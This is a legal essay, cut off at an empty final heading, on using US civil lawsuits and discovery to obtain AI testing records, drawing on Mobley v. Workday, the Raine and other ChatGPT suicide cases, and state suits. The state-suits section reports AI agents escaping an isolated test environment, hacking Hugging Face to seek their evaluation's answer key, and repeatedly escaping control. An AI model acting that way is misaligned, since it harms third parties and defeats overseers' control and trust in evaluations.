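# Civil lawsuits as a way to obtain AI testing records

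## AI test records and the course of a civil lawsuit

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them, in varying depth, for accuracy, safety and bias, and mostly keep the results to themselves. Customers may get a summary. Regulators often see little more, and a person harmed by the system usually sees nothing. In the United States, that person can seek the records by filing a civil lawsuit, because a court can order each side to hand relevant documents to the other. To what extent can lawsuits make test records available, and can they replace mandated evaluations, the tests and audits that a law or regulator requires whether or not anyone sues?

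Derek Mobley was in a typical position for a plaintiff when he sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. According to HR Dive (2024), he says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 positions at companies that screen applicants with Workday software, and that all of them rejected him although he was qualified. Mobley knew his qualifications and his rejections, but he could not know whether the software had marked him down or whether it did the same to other people of his race or age, and only Workday knew whether it had ever checked.

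### The records and who holds them

Evaluation evidence is any record of how someone tested an AI system and how the system performed. Several companies may hold parts of it.

| Record | Contents | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and bias tests | Scores on set tasks; error or selection rates by group | Developer, and any outside evaluator it hired |
| Red-team reports | Accounts of deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave | Developer, outside evaluator |
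| Incident reports | Complaints, accidents and findings about their causes | Developer and customer, each for what reached it |
| Monitoring data | Performance after release, including changes over time | Whoever runs the system |
| Output logs | What users entered and what the system returned | Whoever runs the system |

The customer here is the business that uses the system, such as an employer. It may have the one record the developer lacks, which is whom it hired. Outside evaluators work under contract to developers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) objects that this leaves most of the checking of the most advanced systems to their developers and to firms those developers pay.

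If a plaintiff sues only the employer, the vendor's test records belong to a company outside the case. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) points out that courts protect outsiders more strongly against demands for documents. A plaintiff who sues only the vendor has the same problem with the hiring data, which the vendor's customers hold.

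Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies have and their challengers usually lack: the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A document request cannot supply the last three, so a plaintiff who obtains test results still has to pay an expert to interpret them.

### Existing records, possible tests and tests never run

Some evaluation evidence already exists. The company ran the test and kept the result, and the only dispute is over access.

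If the system still runs, an expert can create new evidence by testing it. For a hiring case, Cen and colleagues suggest that the plaintiff might need permission to send queries to the system, information on how the employer used it, and possibly a sample of identifiable applications. With those, an expert could try to reproduce the imbalance without reading any internal reports. Cen and colleagues treat this access as a partial substitute for documents, which seems right for showing what a system does, though it is much less useful for showing what the company knew.

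Their best example comes from criminal cases about software that interprets DNA samples. After a federal court ordered disclosure of the source code of one such program, FST, an audit found that the program left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA. The documentation did not mention this choice, which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. A New Jersey court then allowed a defendant to examine the code of a similar program, TrueAllele, partly because of the FST audit. But courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele proceedings that Cen and colleagues surveyed. New tests also require the version of the model that made the disputed decision, which may no longer exist because developers update and retire models. A test of this year's model may prove little about the one that rejected an applicant three years ago.

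A court order cannot retrieve data that nobody collected, or the results of a test that nobody ran when they could have changed a decision. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), Mobley's lawyers asked for the group membership of the people in Workday's bias-evaluation data. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the answer and denied the request. A plaintiff can still establish that the test was never run or the data never collected. Sometimes an expert can run the missing test during the lawsuit, which shows how the system behaves but not what the company would have done if it had looked earlier.

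### The two bodies of law

Tort law, which is mostly state law, lets people recover money for wrongful harm other than breach of contract. To prove negligence, the most familiar tort, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused harm as a result. Failing to run a test can be a breach. Kierans and colleagues stress that American courts judge care by what is reasonable, even where a whole industry does less. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost because the tug lacked one. By that reasoning, a developer could be negligent for skipping an inexpensive, obvious test, even if its competitors skip it too. The plaintiff would still have to show that the test would have caught the fault.

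Discrimination law forbids certain decisions, in hiring among other areas, that disadvantage people because of traits such as race, age or disability. Mobley relied on three federal statutes: Title VII of the 1964 Civil Rights Act for race, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act for age, and the Americans with Disabilities Act for disability. A plaintiff may try to prove intent or disparate impact, which is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, without proof of intent. Proving disparate impact depends largely on rates, which can't be calculated from one person's rejections. The numbers needed are in the vendor's bias tests and the employers' hiring records.

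### From complaint to appeal

A suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff must describe the injury, explain how the defendant caused it, show that the court has jurisdiction and ask for relief, according to *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's overview. At this point, plaintiffs have only the evidence they could gather themselves. They can gather a lot if the product is open to the public. The New York Times, suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, fed parts of its own articles to a model and filed the text that came back. An applicant rejected by a screening tool can't test it this way because they don't have access to it.

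The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, often arguing that the complaint states no claim the law recognizes. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they make a plausible case. The plaintiff does not need proof yet but must give enough detail to identify the practice and the harm. Mobley's first complaint failed at this stage in January 2024. According to JD Supra's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss*, the court found that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that he had not made clear whose use of the tools was discriminatory. He amended the complaint, and in July the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the case to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Mobley had filed the suit on February 21, 2023 (Charap and Houri, 2023), so it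 took him almost seventeen months to get past this stage.

Cen and colleagues call the difficulty a "Catch-22". The plaintiff needs some of the company's information to justify a request for it, but the company need not provide any until the plaintiff justifies the request. They find that many cases against AI systems stall at this point. Plaintiffs can sometimes get past it, however. On his second attempt, Mobley got further with a better-drafted complaint, before he had seen any of the test results.

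A plaintiff learns most during discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant information that the other requests. Lawyers can demand documents and data, and can question engineers and managers under oath in depositions. The material must be relevant and not privileged, and the request must be proportional, meaning that the value of the information justifies the burden of producing it. A side that asks the judge for an order must first show relevance and proportionality.

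After discovery, either side may move for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial because no factual dispute requires one. The plaintiff can no longer rely on allegations and needs evidence for every element of the claim. In an AI case, that usually requires an expert with data to analyze. A plaintiff who obtained neither the test records nor the access to run new tests is likely to lose at this stage, even if the system was biased.

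Few civil cases reach trial. Of the 407,379 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, 1,681, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* puts the 1990 share at 4.3%. One large category of personal injury suits lowers the recent share, but without it the share is still only about 0.6%. Employment discrimination cases under federal law reached trial slightly more often, with 98 trials in 10,185 cases. These figures understate how often records change hands, since a case can go through years of discovery without reaching trial, but they do show how rarely anyone presents such records in open court. The median civil case that reached trial in the year to June 2026 took 33.7 months from filing, according to U.S.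 Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*.

The parties can settle at any time, and often do so just after the defendant hands over documents. Cen and colleagues report that companies often settled when courts forced disclosure and the flaws were clear. The public may then see none of the extensive information the plaintiff's lawyers obtained. U.S. Courts warns in its guide for journalists that material exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record, and that evidence and settlement terms may remain unavailable to the public after a case settles.

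An appeal adds almost no new facts because the higher court reviews the existing record for legal error. A plaintiff who lost a dispute over documents must normally wait for the final judgment before appealing that ruling.

### The two burdens of proof

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence on a point for the judge or jury to decide it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury. In most civil cases, the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that the point is more likely true than not. If the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced, the side with the burden of persuasion loses.

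The plaintiff normally has the burden of proof, so missing information favors the defendant, which is a problem when the defendant holds that information. *Understanding Evidence*, a legal textbook, quotes the Supreme Court in its section *Allocation of Burdens* (2018) for the ordinary rule that fairness does not require a litigant to prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". A vendor's bias tests seem to fit that description. But the principle only guides how burdens are allocated, and according to the same section, the plaintiff bears the risk of failing to prove the claim by default.

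A presumption directs the court to treat one fact as established once a party proves another. In federal court, U.S. Code's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* requires the opponent to produce evidence against the presumed fact but leaves the burden of persuasion where it was, unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. A company facing an ordinary presumption that its tool was untested could meet it by producing a test report. The plaintiff would gain the report but would still bear the burden of persuasion.

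State law can give presumptions more weight than federal law does. The Indiana Courts' *Indiana Rules of Evidence* repeat the federal wording and add that a presumption keeps its effect even after contrary evidence comes in. Such a rule can also matter in federal court. Federal courts hear claims under federal law, which include most large hiring discrimination suits, and disputes between residents of different states over more than $75,000, which include many injury claims against technology companies. In those injury claims, the federal judge applies state tort law and gives a state presumption on the claim the effect it has under state law, while federal rules govern discovery. If the case stays in state court, the state's discovery rules apply.

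### Three levers and a standard of comparison

A plaintiff facing a company that holds the evidence can use discovery, sanctions for missing records, or rules that shift a burden of proof. Discovery can produce records that exist, and sometimes gives the plaintiff access to run a new test. Courts can impose sanctions for spoliation, the loss, destruction or alteration of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. The best-known sanction is the adverse inference, which lets the jury assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Burden-shifting helps most directly when no one ran a test, because a company that must prove its system sound has little evidence to present if it never tested the system.

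Sanctions and burden-shifting can decide a case without anyone finding out how the system performs. Cen and colleagues would even let a company that valued secrecy highly enough accept an adverse inference instead of giving access. That might satisfy the plaintiff, but the next applicant would learn nothing new about the system.

A lawsuit's value as a source of testing records depends less on who wins than on whether a mandated evaluation would have produced the same information sooner and for more people. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that in the Workday suit, a magistrate judge ruled on access to the company's bias-test data in May 2026, thirty-nine months after the complaint, and held the data privileged. A judgment or settlement in a group action may benefit thousands of people, even if only the lawyers and experts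 see the records. The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* describes courts as increasingly taking on a regulator's role because comprehensive rules are lacking. Its example is an order that OpenAI preserve all ChatGPT user logs, including those that users had deleted, though such an order binds only one company in one dispute.

Testing laws and lawsuits are more evenly matched in the information they produce. A testing law yields the tests its drafters thought to require, while a plaintiff who reaches discovery can request an engineer's email about a test that went badly and question the manager who read it.

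## Product liability claims that put testing in issue

A plaintiff can demand test records in discovery only if they are relevant to a disputed issue, so the choice of claim largely determines which records the plaintiff can obtain. Product liability is the part of tort law that deals with injuries from defective products, and its three main claims are negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

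Matthew and Maria Raine make all three claims against OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and they sued in San Francisco that August. They allege that the chatbot, then running on the GPT-4o model, discussed suicide methods with Adam and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames what it calls his misuse of the product.

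### What each claim makes relevant

To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of harm. A red-team report in which the chatbot encourages a tester who pretends to be suicidal would show that the company did foresee it. Without such a report, the plaintiff has to argue about what the company should have expected, and the company can answer that nobody could have known. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI made that argument in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, telling a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Test records can show how often a model helps users who describe violent plans, but not what one user intended. Their value in such a case therefore depends largely on whether the court asks if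 the company could have foreseen violence by users like the gunman, or only if it could have foreseen his particular plan.

Courts use two tests for defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The company's internal test results matter little under this test, and the conversation itself may be the best evidence. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the danger of the design against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. Many states also require the plaintiff to identify a safer alternative that was feasible at the time. Developers usually compare several versions of a model before releasing one, so a record that a safer version existed and worked nearly as well would be very strong evidence. The Raines have no such record so far, but they point out that ChatGPT already refused to reproduce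 copyrighted text. They argue that OpenAI could therefore have made ChatGPT end a conversation about suicide methods.

The value of these records varies considerably by state. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff may use either test. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which would be hard for a developer that had done no relevant testing. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court preferred the consumer-expectation test and declined to require a safer alternative. Plaintiffs there can win more easily without internal records, but they also have a somewhat weaker reason to demand them.

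Failure-to-warn claims depend on knowledge of the danger. In California, under *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), a manufacturer must warn of risks that it knew about or that the best scientific knowledge of the time could have revealed. An internal test can prove that the company knew of a risk, and published research can prove that the risk was knowable even if the company never looked for it. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have changed the outcome, which no test of the model can establish.

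### The duty to test and punitive damages

Skipping a test can breach the duty of care, but courts have been reluctant to treat it as a separate wrong. A Florida appeals court held in *Adams v. G.D. Searle* (1991) that the duty to test is part of the duties to design carefully and to warn. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a case about breast implants, a California appeals court refused to hold a manufacturer liable for failing to run long-term studies when nobody knew what those studies would have found. Plaintiffs therefore tend to plead poor testing as a fact that supports their other claims.

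The objection in *Valentine* seems weaker for software. Conducting a missing study of implants might take a decade, while an expert can test a chatbot in days if the right version still exists. The results would give the court a good idea of what the developer would have found by testing.

Internal records matter even more when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. California allows them if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual preponderance of the evidence. Malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The classic example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, but the company sold the car without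 inexpensive fixes. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

A plaintiff seeking punitive damages from a corporation in California must show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it. A bad test result doesn't prove that by itself, so the plaintiff also needs evidence of who read the report and what they decided, usually from emails and depositions. The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide. They based the allegation on changes in the guidelines the company publishes for its models' behavior, but they would need internal records to show why OpenAI made those changes.

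### Getting past the pleading stage without internal records

Two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), set the plausibility standard for complaints in federal court. The judge first sets aside legal conclusions and bare assertions, then decides whether the remaining facts support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable. The judge would set aside "the company failed to test adequately" but would consider an employee's account of a shortened test. The *Twombly* majority worried that the cost of discovery pushes defendants to settle weak cases, so the standard, by design, prevents some plaintiffs from obtaining the defendant's files.

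Federal courts relax this standard for facts that only the defendant knows. A plaintiff may plead these "on information and belief", which means having grounds to believe them but not yet being able to prove them. California's state courts, which do not follow *Twombly*, require plaintiffs to plead the basic facts behind each element but accept less detail about matters the defendant knows better. Most of the ChatGPT injury cases are in those courts, which helps the plaintiffs.

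Users and their families also start with a record of what the system did, which Derek Mobley lacked in his case against Workday. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, is suing OpenAI in San Francisco. He told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Chat logs can make a design claim plausible before any discovery, though they don't show what the company had tested. Defendants can use the logs too. In OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objected that the Raines had quoted selected parts of Adam's chats, and it filed the transcripts with the court under seal.

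Plaintiffs can also test a public product themselves or use someone else's tests. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some protections in ChatGPT's version for teenagers did not work as intended. But OpenAI introduced that version only in August 2026, so a test of it proves little about the product a teenager used in 2025.

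Plaintiffs fill many of the remaining gaps in their evidence with press reports. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the fund and three other nonprofits filed against five AI developers, describes AI agents acting without human control. It cites the New York Times for an attempt to hack a university's digital library, BBC News for unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and ABC News for a false report to the Philadelphia police. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's attorney general cites earlier lawsuits by bereaved parents. A judge can accept all this at the pleading stage. But a dozen complaints may rest on the same two or three news stories, so the number of complaints doesn't reliably show how much evidence there is.

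Former employees are often the only outside source on testing. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Statements like this help a plaintiff get to discovery, but at trial the plaintiff would need testimony about particular tests.

### *Garcia* and the barriers to suit

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of whether such claims could survive a motion to dismiss. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of her claims proceed, including negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

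The company denied that its app was a product. This matters because strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, applies only to products. Courts had often refused to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters sued after relying on an encyclopedia and needing liver transplants. They lost because the court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, although it suggested that faulty software might be. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing whether to release criminal defendants was not a product under New Jersey law.

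Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to verify users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. A plaintiff who fails to establish that an app is a product can still sue for negligence, which does not require one.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment gave its users a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, so the company could raise the defense again with more evidence.

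Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a third possible barrier. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss, so *Garcia* did not settle how it applies to chatbots. OpenAI has raised it in *Raine*. Plaintiffs can reply that a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, not from another person. They can also cite *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed crash said that a Snapchat filter displaying the user's speed had encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar their claim because it concerned how Snap had designed its own product.

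A plaintiff can best avoid all three defenses by attacking the system's design and saying as little as possible about the ideas in its output. This approach also strengthens the case for obtaining test records. If the alleged defect is a missing age check or a safeguard that weakens in long conversations, the developer's tests of that feature are plainly relevant.

*Garcia* has limited weight as a precedent because it is one trial judge's ruling on a complaint, it does not bind California's courts, and the parties settled before an appellate court could review it.

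Arbitration clauses can keep a case out of court. By accepting the terms of use, a customer may agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator, who usually allows less discovery and holds no public hearing. In September 2025, a mother told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration under terms her son had accepted at 15. Minors can often void such contracts, and relatives who sue for their own losses may never have agreed to them, but an adult user has weaker grounds for avoiding arbitration.

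### The week of testing before GPT-4o's release

The Raines' most direct allegation about testing is that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into about a week. They say the company did so to launch before a competing Google announcement in May 2024.

The public source is a July 2024 Washington Post article in which employees said that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush through a new testing procedure to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. An OpenAI representative said that the tests had taken a week, which was enough to complete them, but acknowledged that the schedule had been squeezed. A spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners". The dispute is therefore largely about whether a week was enough.

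Two details weaken the allegation as evidence in *Raine*. The hurried procedure covered catastrophic risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, not conversations with a suicidal teenager. It was also only part of the testing. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o describes work by more than 100 outside red-teamers between early March and late June 2024, some of it after the first release. The Raines can still argue that a company that rushed its most serious tests probably rushed others.

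None of this came from discovery. The article appeared more than a year before the Raines sued, and repeating its claims in a complaint does not prove them. The records that could settle the matter are the original test plan, the results, any tests of long conversations about self-harm, and the messages in which managers approved the release date.

### *Raine* and the coordinated California cases

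By October 2025, *Raine* had reached discovery. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had asked the family for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial.

In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven newer suits asked California's courts to put their cases and *Raine* before one judge. They alleged that OpenAI had designed and distributed ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails", and they expected discovery to involve terabytes of data. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted the request and included four more cases, for a total of twelve (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*). The group became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431.

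The Raines had reason to object, because the order stayed every case until a coordination judge took over. The parties still had to discuss any disputes about incomplete discovery responses but could not file motions about them, so the Raines could not ask a judge to make OpenAI produce anything. The order also stopped challenges to the complaints and set no trial date. Coordination clearly helps the newer plaintiffs, because one judge can rule once on GPT-4o's test records and the families can share the cost of experts to read them.

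The proceeding included 19 suits when the court chose lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that it had reached 33 by December 1, 2026. Each new case makes the test records more valuable to the plaintiffs as a group and gives OpenAI more reason to fight over them.

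### The state suits

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Florida had sued in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a similar case by Texas.

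The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection law. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. This may be a more direct route to test records than product liability, because a court must learn what the tests were to decide whether a company told the truth about them. Florida uses both routes. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists four counts of deceptive and unfair practices, two of negligence and two of product liability, among others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

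Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The count follows an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents escaped to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter to OpenAI that August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other states said that the agents were trying to get the answer key to their own evaluation, and that OpenAI learned of the escape only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

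Test records are evidence about a product in the chatbot cases, but Iowa alleges in its separate count that the testing itself was wrongful. Almost every record of how OpenAI ran and supervised those tests could therefore be relevant to that count. For example, OpenAI was told in the August letter to preserve materials on hacking evaluations, earlier unauthorized intrusions, the rules for keeping evaluations safe, and staff complaints about safeguards.

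In November, California sued over the same incident. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI might answer that its methods were normal. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems or on written instructions to keep models under control during tests. Under the reasoning of the tugboat case, OpenAI could still have been careless even if its methods were common.

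### Investigating before suing

A private plaintiff has almost no power to demand documents before filing a suit. California allows limited discovery before a suit to preserve evidence, but not to find out whether a claim exists. A state attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena before deciding whether to sue. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that a federal agency may demand records even out of "nothing more than official curiosity", provided that it has authority to investigate and its demand is reasonably specific and relevant. California's courts apply a similar test to state subpoenas, so the state largely avoids the problem of needing a company's information in order to ask for it.

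Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 for all potentially relevant documents, data and information (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served the company with an investigative subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

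California's results were mixed. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public has only the state's description of this admission. Otherwise, the complaint says, OpenAI sent the office public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI had been friendlier about a separate subpoena from several states looking into the safety of ChatGPT's users. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* reports that the company promised to respond "constructively".

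A company that resists a subpoena does not automatically face a penalty, because the state must first ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Suing also gives California ordinary discovery.

States have other advantages. They can seek penalties and court orders without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, and a user's arbitration agreement does not bind them. Funding is also less of an obstacle. The Iowa Attorney General's Office asked to hire a private firm and pay it a share of any recovery, because the case would need extensive resources and involved claims that no court had yet decided. But an attorney general chooses which incidents to pursue, and the families in San Francisco have no automatic right to the records a state collects, so they may have to request the same ones from OpenAI themselves.

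## What discovery rules let a plaintiff obtain

Once a suit is under way, a private plaintiff can demand many of the records that an attorney general can subpoena before suing. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* contains the federal rules, which apply to AI companies as they do to any other party. Discovery usually begins after the lawyers meet to plan it, though judges often postpone it while they consider a motion to dismiss.

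Each side must hand over some documents without waiting for a request, but only those it may use to support its own case. An AI developer would therefore disclose a report that makes its model look safe, but could wait for a request before producing an unfavorable one.

### Relevance and proportionality

Rule 26(b)(1) lets a party obtain anything that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. The material need not be admissible at trial, so a plaintiff can get an engineer's secondhand account of a failed test even if no jury will ever hear it. To judge proportionality, a court considers six factors:

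- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the information
- each side's resources
- how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues
- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit

An individual who sues an AI developer nearly always has less access to the relevant information and fewer resources, and both factors favor allowing discovery. The amount in dispute may not, since one rejected applicant's lost wages are small compared with the cost of a large data request. A developer's argument that a request is too burdensome is weak against a finished test report, which costs little to produce, and much stronger against a demand for billions of chat logs.

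*Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors over the Llama models, shows how much the scope of a request matters. According to Cen and colleagues, the court refused to order production of the raw material behind Meta's fine-tuning data (the examples used to adjust a model after its main training). It relied on Meta's technical paper, which described that material as "massive compared to the datasets actually used". It did order Meta to produce the fine-tuning data for one safety category, intellectual property.

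Judges can also divide discovery into phases. Two Black homeowners are suing State Farm over software that they say subjects Black customers' insurance claims to more scrutiny. The first phase covered only which tools State Farm used. It produced about 14,700 pages and identified nearly two dozen tools, but did not reveal whether anyone had tested them for racial bias. State Farm then asked the court to decide from that record whether the case could proceed as a class action. The judge refused in June 2025 and ordered the second phase.

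### Document requests and control

Rule 34 is the main tool for getting test records. It lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents, data and physical things in the other side's "possession, custody, or control", according to FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34*. The company normally has 30 days to respond. If it objects, it must give specific reasons and say whether it is withholding anything for those reasons.

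A family suing a chatbot company in federal court might ask for the following:

> For each version of the model that served users between May 1, 2024 and April 30, 2025, produce:
>
> 1. plans for any test of how the model responds to users who mention suicide or self-harm, including tests of long conversations;
> 2. the prompts, settings, outputs and scores from each test, including tests the company stopped, repeated or left out of published reports;
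> 3. comparisons with any other version the company considered releasing;
> 4. reports of similar incidents after release;
> 5. documents sufficient to show who received the results before release and what they decided.

The dates limit the request to versions that the victim could have used, and the comparisons may reveal a safer design. An expert can use the outputs to check the scores, which depend on how someone graded the answers. Asking for "documents sufficient to show" a fact, rather than every email that mentions it, makes the request harder to attack as excessive than a demand for "all documents concerning safety" would be.

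The definitions in a discovery request also need care. Workday told Derek Mobley's lawyers that it had no bias-evaluation data because its tool was "an algorithm, not a model", although its own fact sheet said the company had run statistical tests for bias. A better request would cover any test of the tool, whatever the company calls the tool or the test.

Rule 34 also reaches documents outside a company's own files if the company has "control" of them, meaning the legal right to obtain them on demand. A developer whose contract entitles it to an outside evaluator's report must therefore produce the report even if the only copy is on the evaluator's computer. The federal appeals court for California and other western states applied this definition in *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999) and refused to extend it to documents that a party could probably get just by asking. Courts in New York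 may find control where a party has only the practical ability to obtain the documents. In the *Mobley* discovery dispute, Workday and its customers have each pointed to the other as the source of applicants' data.

Teachers in Houston had a similar problem when they challenged job decisions based on software that scored them by their students' test results. The school district said the source code was not in its possession, custody or control, and the vendor, SAS, treated the code as a trade secret. The teachers' expert eventually saw some of the code but still could not reproduce the scores. Each teacher's score depended on data about many other teachers and students.

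### Company depositions and subpoenas

Documents seldom show why a company ended a test early or ignored its results. To find out, a plaintiff can use Rule 30(b)(6) to list topics and require the company to send someone to testify about them on its behalf. The witness does not need personal knowledge, but the company must prepare them with information reasonably available to it. The witness's answers bind the company, and an answer of "I don't know" can bind it too.

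These witnesses can be wrong. In *Kadrey*, Meta's representative testified that the company could not find evidence of what it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Meta later produced a former employee's download logs. The plaintiffs also learned of an internal database showing that Meta had approved such sources, but only because a document they had received linked to it. In November 2025 the court ordered further searches, five months after it had ruled for Meta on the main copyright question. The rules require a company to correct an incomplete answer when it learns of the error, but the other side may have to find the error first.

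A plaintiff can use a Rule 45 subpoena to seek evidence from people and organizations that are not parties to the lawsuit. The plaintiff could subpoena an evaluation firm for its raw results, drafts and correspondence with the developer, or an employer for the settings it chose for a hiring tool and records of whom it hired. The recipient can ask a court to cancel or narrow the subpoena, and courts must protect nonparties from significant expense.

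Discovery can be slow. In a suit against the contractors behind MiDAS, software that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud, lawyers subpoenaed the state agency that had used it. The agency produced only 11 emails voluntarily and did not fully comply for eight months. It estimated that checking contractors' emails for privilege would cost $1.5 million. For claimants' records, it proposed to print and scan each of the system's screens, although the other side said a single database query could export the same data. The court rejected the cost argument and held that the agency could not use its superior knowledge of its own data to obstruct discovery.

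### Motions to compel

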